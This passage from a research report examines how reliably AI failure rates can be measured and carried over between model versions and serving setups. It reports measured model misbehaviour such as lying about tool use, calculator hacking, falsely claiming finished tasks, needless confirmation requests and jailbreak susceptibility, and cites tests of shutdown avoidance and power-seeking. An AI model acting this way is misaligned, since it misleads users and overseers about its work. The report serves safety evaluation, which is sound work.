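Because all the copies shared one design, OpenAI could restore an earlier version for everyone in about a day, whereas a pump manufacturer with a bad design has to replace parts in every pump.

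### The same weights on different servers

Copies can also behave differently when their weights are identical. In 2025, Anthropic had to explain a real decline in quality. A year earlier, when users complained that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic answered that tens of thousands of identical servers were all loading the same unchanging file, and that he could see nowhere drift could happen. The programmer Simon Willison recorded the comment. Clinton may well have been right about Claude 3.

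In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's Sam McAllister traced it to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

| Fault | What went wrong | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | Misconfigured servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
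| Compiler bug | Servers sometimes dropped the likeliest next word from consideration | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The routing error began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), gives 4 September as the date the fault ended.

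A customer's chance of encountering the fault depended heavily on how they accessed the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages probably went there too.

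Suppose Sonnet 4 gives a seriously wrong answer 0.1% of the time on the right servers and 5% of the time on the wrong ones, and that each session stays on one server. If 0.8% of sessions are misrouted, the overall failure rate is 0.14% and ρ within a session is about 0.014. For sessions of 50 messages, clustering reduces the effective sample by about 40%, which an assessor could easily offset by collecting more data. But if 16% of sessions are misrouted, the failure rate rises to 0.88%, and a forecast based on early August would be about six times too low no matter how many responses it used.

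With the compiler bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result could depend on which computations ran before or after the faulty one and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Testers repeating a prompt on one server with little other traffic might never have seen the bug.

In 2026 Anthropic had similar trouble with the software around its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its products:

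- On 4 March, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code.
- On 26 March, they introduced a bug that made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour.
- On 16 April, they added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%.

Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The changes did not affect people who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

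In these cases, failures clustered by server, session, product and date. The copies did not all fail together, as they would if the weights alone determined failure, and the failures were not spread randomly across requests. A failure rate therefore describes a model version on a particular serving system, and an assessor needs a reason to apply it to another.

### Copies that work together

Agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, increasingly work in groups. If agents failed independently, adding more of them should make a group safer. Nine agents that each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a fault would all miss it only about once in 500 tries.

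Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model, and found that teams often did worse. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

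Another task was to recommend news articles when the most popular ones were mostly misinformation. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. The table gives the team's average safety score minus the single agent's, in percentage points.

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | Between −12 and −17 |
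| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | Between −12 and −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | Between −12 and −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | Between −12 and −17 |

An assessor could not have predicted the team results from the single-agent results. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and assumes that another is checking the whole. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was harmful and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they accounted for 84% of it. The evidence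 was weaker on the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write a safety specification closed most of the gap. This suggests the failure rate depends on how people organise the agents as well as on the weights. The experiments used only Claude models on tasks where a perfect answer was impossible, so they can't show how large the gap is in ordinary work.

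Agents that serve different people have similar problems. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five models from three developers in 77 scenarios where users had to share something scarce. In one arrangement, a single agent served everyone. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could send one another messages. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

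| Task and measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget, percentage of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Merging code before a deadline, percentage of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Booking urgent clinic visits when information arrives in pieces, success rate | 85% | 70% |

In the budget task, as groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. A failure rate per agent would not capture this drop, because doing nothing is harmless for an agent working alone on a small job but harmful when every agent does it.

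Exchanging messages did not always help the agents. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 agents that could read shared patient notes but not message one another succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% for agents that could message. The Opus 5 teams did better still when Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on whatever it learned and book before ending the call. They then reached 95%, well above the single agent's 84%. The tasks measured how well groups performed, not how often they caused serious harm, but the results show that a few lines of instructions can change the size and even the direction of the gap between a team and a single agent.

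Identical agents can also interfere with each other without communicating. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts each chose between service A, which could complete six jobs, and service B, which could complete two. They could not see one another's choices. When all nine picked A, they completed only six jobs and left B unused. If each agent had picked A with 81% probability, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. Each choice was a separate draw given the prompt, so the agents satisfied the independence equation but still crowded onto one service.

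### Data that would settle the question

Developers could measure most of these effects from their own logs. For each graded response, they would need to record:

- the exact model version, system prompt and safeguards
- the type of prompt, with a code that links near-identical ones
- the time and the session
- the hardware, server configuration and product
- whether other agents were involved, and how many
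- whether the response failed, and how someone found out

The log has to include successes as well as failures, because a failure rate needs a denominator.

Daily counts would give a simple check on whether responses fail independently. At the rate OpenAI measured for calculator hacking, a million independent responses a day would produce about 352 cases, with a standard deviation of about 19. If the standard deviation were actually 60, the variance would be about ten times that expected under independence, and each day's million responses would give only as much information about the failure rate as about 100,000 independent ones. The correlation between responses would be only about 0.00001, far too small to notice by comparing pairs. Sorting the same data by server, product and type of prompt would show where the extra variation came from.

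Experiments could separate causes that are hard to tell apart in the logs. A developer could send the same prompts to every serving system at the same hour, then repeat the test after each software change. It could also give the same jobs to one, four and sixteen agents.

Anthropic's 2025 account provides part of such a record by breaking down the routing error by platform and date, but it counts misrouted requests rather than bad answers. McAllister explained that the company's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed. Automatic graders that keep only a label for each conversation might reduce the privacy problem, though the company would still have to check the graders against real examples.

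An assessor has no counts to compare for a severe failure that has never happened. They could use the ρ estimated from milder failures, but would need a reason to think that the same prompts, settings and servers trigger both kinds.

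## How much of an old model's record applies to its replacement

The next version of a model is often close to release by the time the developer has graded enough responses to know the current version's failure rate well. The old record is then useful mainly as evidence about the new model. Engineers who replace safety software in nuclear plants and railways have the same problem and usually argue that the new system is at least as good as the old one. The strength of that argument depends less on the old record than one might expect.

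### The claim that a replacement is no worse

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, put the argument into mathematical form. A new system, B, replaces an old one, A, and does the same job in the same conditions. Each has an unknown probability of failure on demand. A single number, c, represents the assessor's confidence in the no-worse-than-existing claim, which is that B fails no more often than A.

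Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state, before testing, how plausible every combination of failure probabilities for A and B is. Few people could defend such a detailed opinion. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao used for correlated tests, requires only the few beliefs that the assessor can defend and uses the least favourable opinion consistent with them.

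In the simplest case, the assessor knows that A fails with probability p. With probability c, B is no worse, so it fails with a probability of at most p. With probability 1 − c, B is worse. The assessor has not said how much worse, so the least favourable possibility is that B fails every time. B's worst-case expected failure probability is therefore

c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − c(1 − p)

If p = 0.0001 and c = 0.99, the bound is about 0.0101, or roughly one failure in 99 requests. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt about B, so until someone tests B, a longer record for A would barely lower it. Even if A never failed, the bound would fall only to 0.0100, whereas raising c to 0.999 would cut it to 0.0011.

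It is hard to say what c should be. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had estimated it, though they suggest that 0.5 is a cautious choice when programmers have just fixed some bugs. For language models, OpenAI's published rates give a rough idea. Williams and colleagues list the rates of nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and extremism, before and after three successive replacements from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The rate fell in 13 of these 27 comparisons and rose in 14. Some of the changes were small enough to be due to chance, but the figures give little support for a c much above 0.5 for any one kind of failure. At c = 0.5, the bound is at least 0.5 however good the old model was.

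### Why the bound stops falling

Confidence in B rises quickly once it passes tests, because a system that always fails can't pass even one. In another example from Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor is 99% sure that A fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that B is no worse. In the worst case, the 1% and 10% doubts don't overlap and add up to 11%, leaving an 89% chance that B also fails at most once in 1,000 demands.

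| Tests B has passed | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 |

After ten passed tests, the possibility that the system fails about 10% of the time raises the bound most, because such a system has a 37% chance of passing all ten. Further passed tests make that failure rate unlikely too. But the bound never falls below 0.001, even after a million passed tests, although a system that failed once in 1,000 demands would almost certainly have failed by then.

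This floor exists because the assessor gave only upper limits. "At most once in 1,000" allows for exactly once in 1,000, and "no worse" allows for equally bad. The least favourable opinion therefore gives no probability to B being better than 0.001. Tests can't give probability to a possibility that started with none, so they can't remove the floor.

To remove the floor on the bound, the assessor has to state how likely it is that A's failure rate is far below 0.001. One way is to assign a probability to A having no faults. If that probability is 50%, the bound falls to 0.000037 after 10,000 tests and keeps falling with more tests. Someone assessing a language model probably can't use this method.

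A long record can also support a full distribution for A's failure probability. In one example, the distribution has an average of 0.001 and the assessor is 90% sure that B is no worse than A. The bound falls to 0.00026 after 10,000 tests and 0.00014 after 100,000. It can't fall below about 0.0001, because in the worst case B is worse than A exactly where A is at its best. If the assessor is 99% sure, that limit drops to 0.00001.

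For common misbehaviour, a developer's record may be large enough to determine the old model's rate almost exactly. The distribution is then very narrow, and the floor is close to the old rate. A no-worse claim can help show that the new model is about as good as the old one, but showing that it is better requires other evidence.

If an assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, using A's distribution as the starting point for B gives the worst case before testing, but Littlewood and colleagues showed that it becomes optimistic once B starts passing tests. If A might be very poor, using its distribution means treating B as possibly just as poor, and a long run of passes soon rules that out. But B could also be mediocre even if A is very poor, and that is harder to rule out. For a distribution with an average of 0.001, this method gives an expected failure probability of about 0.000009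 after 100,000 passed tests, while the worst case is 0.000026, about three times as high.

Sometimes an assessor would do better to ignore the old system. In one example, an assessor who was 90% confident that the new system, B, was no worse than the old one needed 100,000 passed tests to bring the bound down to 0.000114. The standard calculation, which uses only B's own tests, supports the same bound with 99% confidence after about 40,000 passed tests.

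### When a longer record makes the case weaker

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, extended the method to proven-in-use arguments in which the system, its surroundings or both may change. They read IEC 61508 as accepting past service as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too strict, because a small change rarely ruins a system and only makes the old record less relevant.

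Evidence that a new system improves on the old one varies greatly in strength. If engineers add an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system, any input that makes the new system fail should also have made the old one fail. An AI developer that adds an output filter to an unchanged model can make a similar argument, provided that wrongly blocking a good answer doesn't count as a failure. Retraining is more like a bug fix or a new production method. It may remove known faults and introduce others, so the developer can only point to how often such changes have helped in the past.

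One of their examples is a self-driving car that has driven in one city and is about to start in another. The company is 90% sure that in each city the car causes a fatal accident at most once in 10 billion miles. It wants 95% confidence that the rate in the new city is no higher than one in 100 million miles, roughly the average for human drivers. Using only the new city's record, it would need 75.5 million miles there without a fatality. The table applies Salako and colleagues' formula to show how many miles it would need there if it also used the old city's record.

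| Fatality-free miles in the old city | Miles needed if 95% sure the new city is no worse | Miles needed if 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 81 million | 76 million |
| 100 million | 44 million | None |
| 460 million | 17 million | None |
| 10 billion | 112 million | None |
| 100 billion | 1 billion | 850 million |

At first the old record helps, and with 99% confidence it can replace testing in the new city. But beyond a certain point, more safe miles in the old city increase the number needed in the new one. The company has said there is a 5% chance that the car does worse in the new city, without saying in which cases. The worst case assigns that 5% to a car that is almost perfect in the old city and just misses the target in the new one. Every extra safe mile in the old city is further evidence that the car is almost perfect there, which makes this combination more likely.

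Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody believes this, and they agree that experience would rarely support it. They reply that the company's stated beliefs don't rule it out, so the company should look for evidence that does. For example, it might be able to show that the chance of an improvement doesn't depend on how good the old system was.

A developer that calls a new model "similarly safe or safer" under the EU Code of Practice is making the same kind of claim, though the Code doesn't require it to state c. The mathematics suggests examining the developer's evidence for that claim before considering how long the reference model has gone without an incident.

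### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation reuses a different part of the record, the users' requests. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
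4. Have another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

The simulation stops after one reply, so it leaves out how a user would have reacted. In early experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

The 1.3 million conversations consisted of about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the three earlier models. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out conversations from business accounts, conversations with attached files, and conversations through the API or the coding tool Codex, so the measured rates may not apply to those conversations.

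The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. On 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released, they registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by that model. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

### Forecasts compared with the old rates

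The obvious alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The table compares the two methods for six of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
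| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation was closer than the old rate on 11 of the 20, including the first three but none of the last three. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate on average, and the data did not support this (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis favored the simulation more (p = 0.20), partly because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

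*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's own summary, reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all its forecasts. The published rates imply that using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts for GPT-5.4 would also have given a median error of about 1.5-fold. The largest error from using the old rates would have been about fivefold, for extremism, compared with the simulation's 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

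OpenAI emphasises the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold. The simulation's forecast was closer than the old model's rate for 8 of those 11, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Focusing on the first group favours the simulation, because the old rate is by definition off by at least 1.5-fold there. Nobody can know before release which rates will change that much, either. The overall result of 11 out of 20 is a fairer measure of how well the two methods forecast rates.

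The simulation has a clearer advantage in predicting whether a rate will rise or fall, which the old rate alone can't show. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content and three replacements, it got the direction right in 20 of 27 cases, including 12 of the 13 where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold. OpenAI's standard tests, which use difficult prompts that earlier models had mishandled, got it right in 16 of the 27 and 7 of the 13. A developer deciding whether to delay a release may care more about the direction than the exact rate.

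### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. These were the requests GPT-5.4 had actually received, so any gap between the replayed rate and the real one had to come from the simulation. The researchers also compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolated the effect of the older requests.

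The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If it had reproduced the live service perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from the live service's. They have since fixed this difference. Users' requests apparently changed little between the two models in the ways that mattered for these failures.

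For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt could explain part of this, but the pattern suggests that developers should replay their most recent conversations. Older conversations would also be a poor guide to a model with new abilities, because people would ask it to do things they had never asked of its predecessor.

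Agents are harder to simulate because their replies depend on tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to read files, run programs or contact other services. By the time of replay, those files and services have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI addressed this by having another model imitate the tools. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. The imitator could look at the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A second model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. When the imitator had none of these aids, the second model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when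 the imitator had all of them.

A simulation can look realistic to another model and still give inaccurate failure rates. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the simulated and real rates were similar, but forecasting a replacement's behaviour is harder because the replacement may use the tools differently.

### A failure that the old model did not have

GPT-5's record contained no sign of calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1 and became the most common misbehaviour that OpenAI measured in any of the four models. Williams and colleagues found that their audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. They tested this in hindsight on one fairly common failure, so they call the result limited evidence that the audit works.

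The behaviour persisted in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 at different rates, so testers could have used a list of GPT-5.1's failures to decide what to look for in later models, but not to predict how often they would find it. The researchers looked for other new kinds of misbehaviour in the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found none. They concluded that no new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 responses, assuming the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times.

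### Using public conversations instead

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of the conversations are short, and in about 3% of the sample the user only said hello.

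Five OpenAI models wrote new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rates in the new replies were on average within about threefold of those in real use. On a comparable measure, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the public conversations at about the rate seen in real use, although the conversations predate the behaviour by more than a year.

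The six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents and tools, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, had errors about 37 times larger than the others. WildChat contains little of this kind of work, so replaying more of its conversations would not help.

Outside testers also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which makes some deception harder to spot. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, mostly by worsening forecasts of concealed uncertainty. An estimate this rough would add little for OpenAI, which already knows its old models' rates. It is more useful to a regulator or researcher who has no such rates to apply to the new model.

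### Training the same model twice

A replacement usually differs from its predecessor in data, methods and size. Even if a developer changed none of these, the new model would not behave identically, because training involves chance, such as the random order of the training examples. Researchers can measure this effect by repeating the same training process with different random seeds, the numbers that determine these random choices.

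Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, did this with 150 small models. They used 25 recipes for pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They ran each recipe three times and gave two copies of each resulting model the same safety training in separate runs. They tested all 150 models on about 3,200 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

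The recipe explained 49% of the variation between models in how often the safeguards failed, the pretraining run explained 32%, and the safety training run explained 19%. Which prompts caused the failures depended more on the pretraining run than on the recipe. Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.81 for two runs of the same recipe, hardly more than the 0.78 for two different recipes.

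If larger models behave the same way, how a developer made the replacement matters a great deal. A version that reuses its predecessor's pretraining run probably inherits many of the same specific weak points, so prompts that defeated the old version remain a good test. After a new pretraining run, those prompts are still worth trying, but the new model may have weak points that nobody has found.

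Studies of later training stages have found moderate differences between repeated runs:

- Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on coding problems that it could pass by cheating, then tested it for broader misbehaviour. Repeated runs of one recipe scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With a recipe that first taught the model to see such cheating as acceptable, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55.
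- Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave small models extra training on harmless questions and answers. In the most extreme case, five otherwise identical runs produced models that complied with anywhere from 73% to 82% of unsafe requests.
- *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) measured a side effect of training a model to answer in a certain style. Stereotyped answers became more common in all three runs, by between 0.57 and 1.24 percentage points, though only the largest increase was clearly more than chance.

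In the first of these studies, the two recipes' ranges did not overlap, so the recipe mattered more than chance. Fraser and colleagues likewise found that the extra training made the models less safe in every run, though by varying amounts. A recipe's record therefore seems a reasonable guide to the direction and rough size of an effect, at least for effects this large.

Most safety studies train each model only once, so they can't tell whether a result comes from the training recipe or from chance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares 104 combinations of model and training data, with only one run of each because of the cost, so its uncertainty estimates leave out the variation between runs.

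Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model, and the results may not extend to one. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar again, but the smaller models' never did. Frontier models may therefore vary less from seed to seed than the small models Chang and colleagues tested, though similar predictions on ordinary text don't ensure similar behaviour on rare and difficult requests.

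Chance also limits the claim that a new model is no worse than the old one. If two runs of one recipe are exchangeable, the second has a 50% chance of being at least as safe as the first, ignoring ties. If the developer trained four models and released the safest, a fifth has a 20% chance of being at least as safe as the released one. A developer that repeats a successful recipe can expect a similar model, but to be confident that the new model is no worse, it needs to actually improve the recipe or test the model.

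### Which parts of the record carried over

In OpenAI's data, the requests in an old model's record carried over best to its replacement. They were a good basis for testing the new model, and even public conversations more than a year older than the models were informative about ordinary chat. The kinds of failure also carried over, but the old list could miss new ones. Calculator hacking was missing from one model's record, appeared in the next model, and then persisted. The failure rates were the least dependable. Most of GPT-5.2's rates were within a factor of two of GPT-5.4's, but about a third were not, and there was no way to tell which ones from the old record.

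A developer replacing a model therefore has good reason to keep the old requests and the list of known failures, and to measure the rates again. The evidence comes from one company's chatbot over eight months of fairly small updates. If a replacement could do things its predecessor could not, all three parts of the record would apply less well to it, starting with the requests.

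## Whether testing can reveal rare and severe failures in time

A developer that measures failure rates afresh for each version has to collect the evidence before it replaces that version. A service life of a few weeks doesn't by itself prevent this, even for very low rates. By the 3/n rule, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion independent requests without a failure, and a popular chatbot that answers a billion requests a day reaches that number in three days.

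However, this evidence comes from real users after release. If the true rate is one in a billion, about three people will have encountered the failure by the end of the third day. That may be acceptable for a rude answer, but not for useful help with a biological weapon. The record also includes only the failures that somebody notices, under the conditions that arose in those three days.

### Low failure rates in a busy service

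At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a billion means one failure a day. To keep the chance of any failure in a year below 1%, the rate must be below about one in 36 trillion. Supporting that figure would take about 110 trillion requests without a failure, or 300 years of the same traffic.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same difficulty for aircraft, trains and air traffic control. Designers of civil aircraft often had to keep catastrophic failures to at most one per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

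Suppose a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the assessor started with no opinion about its reliability, treating every failure rate as equally likely. Then

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, an assessor would therefore first need to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

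The number of requests per day does not appear in this formula. More traffic lets a developer demonstrate a lower rate per request, but it also means more requests in the days that remain, and the two effects cancel. For a version that will spend 180 days in service, the formula gives:

| Days without a failure so far | Chance of no failure in the rest of the 180 days |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7% |
| 30 | 17% |
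| 90 | 50% |
| 150 | 83% |

By the time the record is reassuring, most of the version's service life is over.

An assessor who starts with strong confidence in a system gets much better figures, but mainly because of that confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the assessor needs a system with a median life of a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. The assessor essentially has to believe the system meets that requirement before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence that could justify such a belief, including experience with similar products, good development methods, backup systems and mathematical proof, but concluded that even a combination of these would not be enough for complex software.

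Fixing the faults found in testing improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In data from a command and control system, by the 40th failure the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. The faults easiest to trigger show up early, so those that remain take longer to find and contribute less to the failure rate.

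Littlewood and Strigini accepted that some complex products turn out to be extremely reliable. Telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But engineers learned this from the records of many switches already in use, and a large outage in January 1990 showed the limits of those records.

### Conditions that did not arise

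These calculations treat each request, or each hour, as a separate chance to fail. If a severe failure instead happens only in a rare circumstance shared by many requests, such as a breakdown in a service the model's tools rely on, the effective sample size is the number of such circumstances.

The table assumes a billion requests a day and no failures. Its percentages are 95% upper limits.

| What triggers the failure | Upper limit after 3 days | Upper limit after 180 days |
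|---|---|---|
| A feature of one request | 1 in a billion requests | 1 in 60 billion requests |
| A condition that changes every day | 63% of days | 1.7% of days |
| An event that happens once a month | Usually no evidence | 39% of events |
| An event that happens every five years | Usually no evidence | Usually no evidence |

Developers can create some of these circumstances before release, for example by cutting off the model's tools halfway through a task. This is much more efficient than waiting for a breakdown, and it does not put users at risk. It works only for circumstances that testers think of, and only if the simulation is close enough to the real situation.

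### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers can also learn something from prompts that do not produce a failure. A model that refuses a dangerous request today might have had a 0.1% chance of answering it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the prompt's elicitation probability. Their method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment:

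1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt. Testers can sample many answers to the prompt and count the failures. For one specific answer, they can calculate p directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Higher scores still mean greater risk, but the new scale makes the next step possible.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S, the share of prompts that score at least that high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
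4. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The score that one prompt in n should exceed is −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern that makes the line approximately straight.

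Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing a dangerous answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Testers who tried each prompt once would very probably see no dangerous answers. But a line through those two points gives the following forecasts:

| Prompts in deployment | Forecast probability for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
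| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 11% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the riskiest one among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and the corresponding models before safety training.

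Of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the figure was 72%. The average error was about 50-fold, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

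Most of these experiments measured the probability of a single sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for keywords. In 75% of cases, the forecast was right about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights. These tests varied the system prompt, for example by telling the model to act as a medical assistant. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when none of the tested system prompts had made the model more likely than not to pick the bad option. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from its behavior in deployment.

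Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and they had no practical way to check a forecast on that scale. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working. Their method also requires someone to specify the behaviour in advance, so it can't measure the elicitation probability of a failure that nobody has imagined.

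### Requests missing from the test

A straight line through the highest scores can be badly wrong if the test lacks the riskiest kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that appears once in 100 million requests and usually gets the model to comply with something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion requests would contain about a hundred.

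They show that, for a large class of distributions and a large enough test, the error in the forecast is approximately

forecast − highest actual score ≈ T + C − G

T is statistical noise from the limited number of test prompts. In the usual form of the method, it makes forecasts somewhat too high on average, which fits the results of Jones and colleagues. C depends on whether the true pattern curves away from the straight line, and it can be positive or negative. G is the extra height of the risky prompts that are missing from the test. It can't be negative, so missing kinds of prompt can only lower the forecast.

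A larger test reduces G only once it includes the missing kind of prompt. Until then, scores on ordinary prompts may contain no information about that kind, and no method of extrapolation can make up for that.

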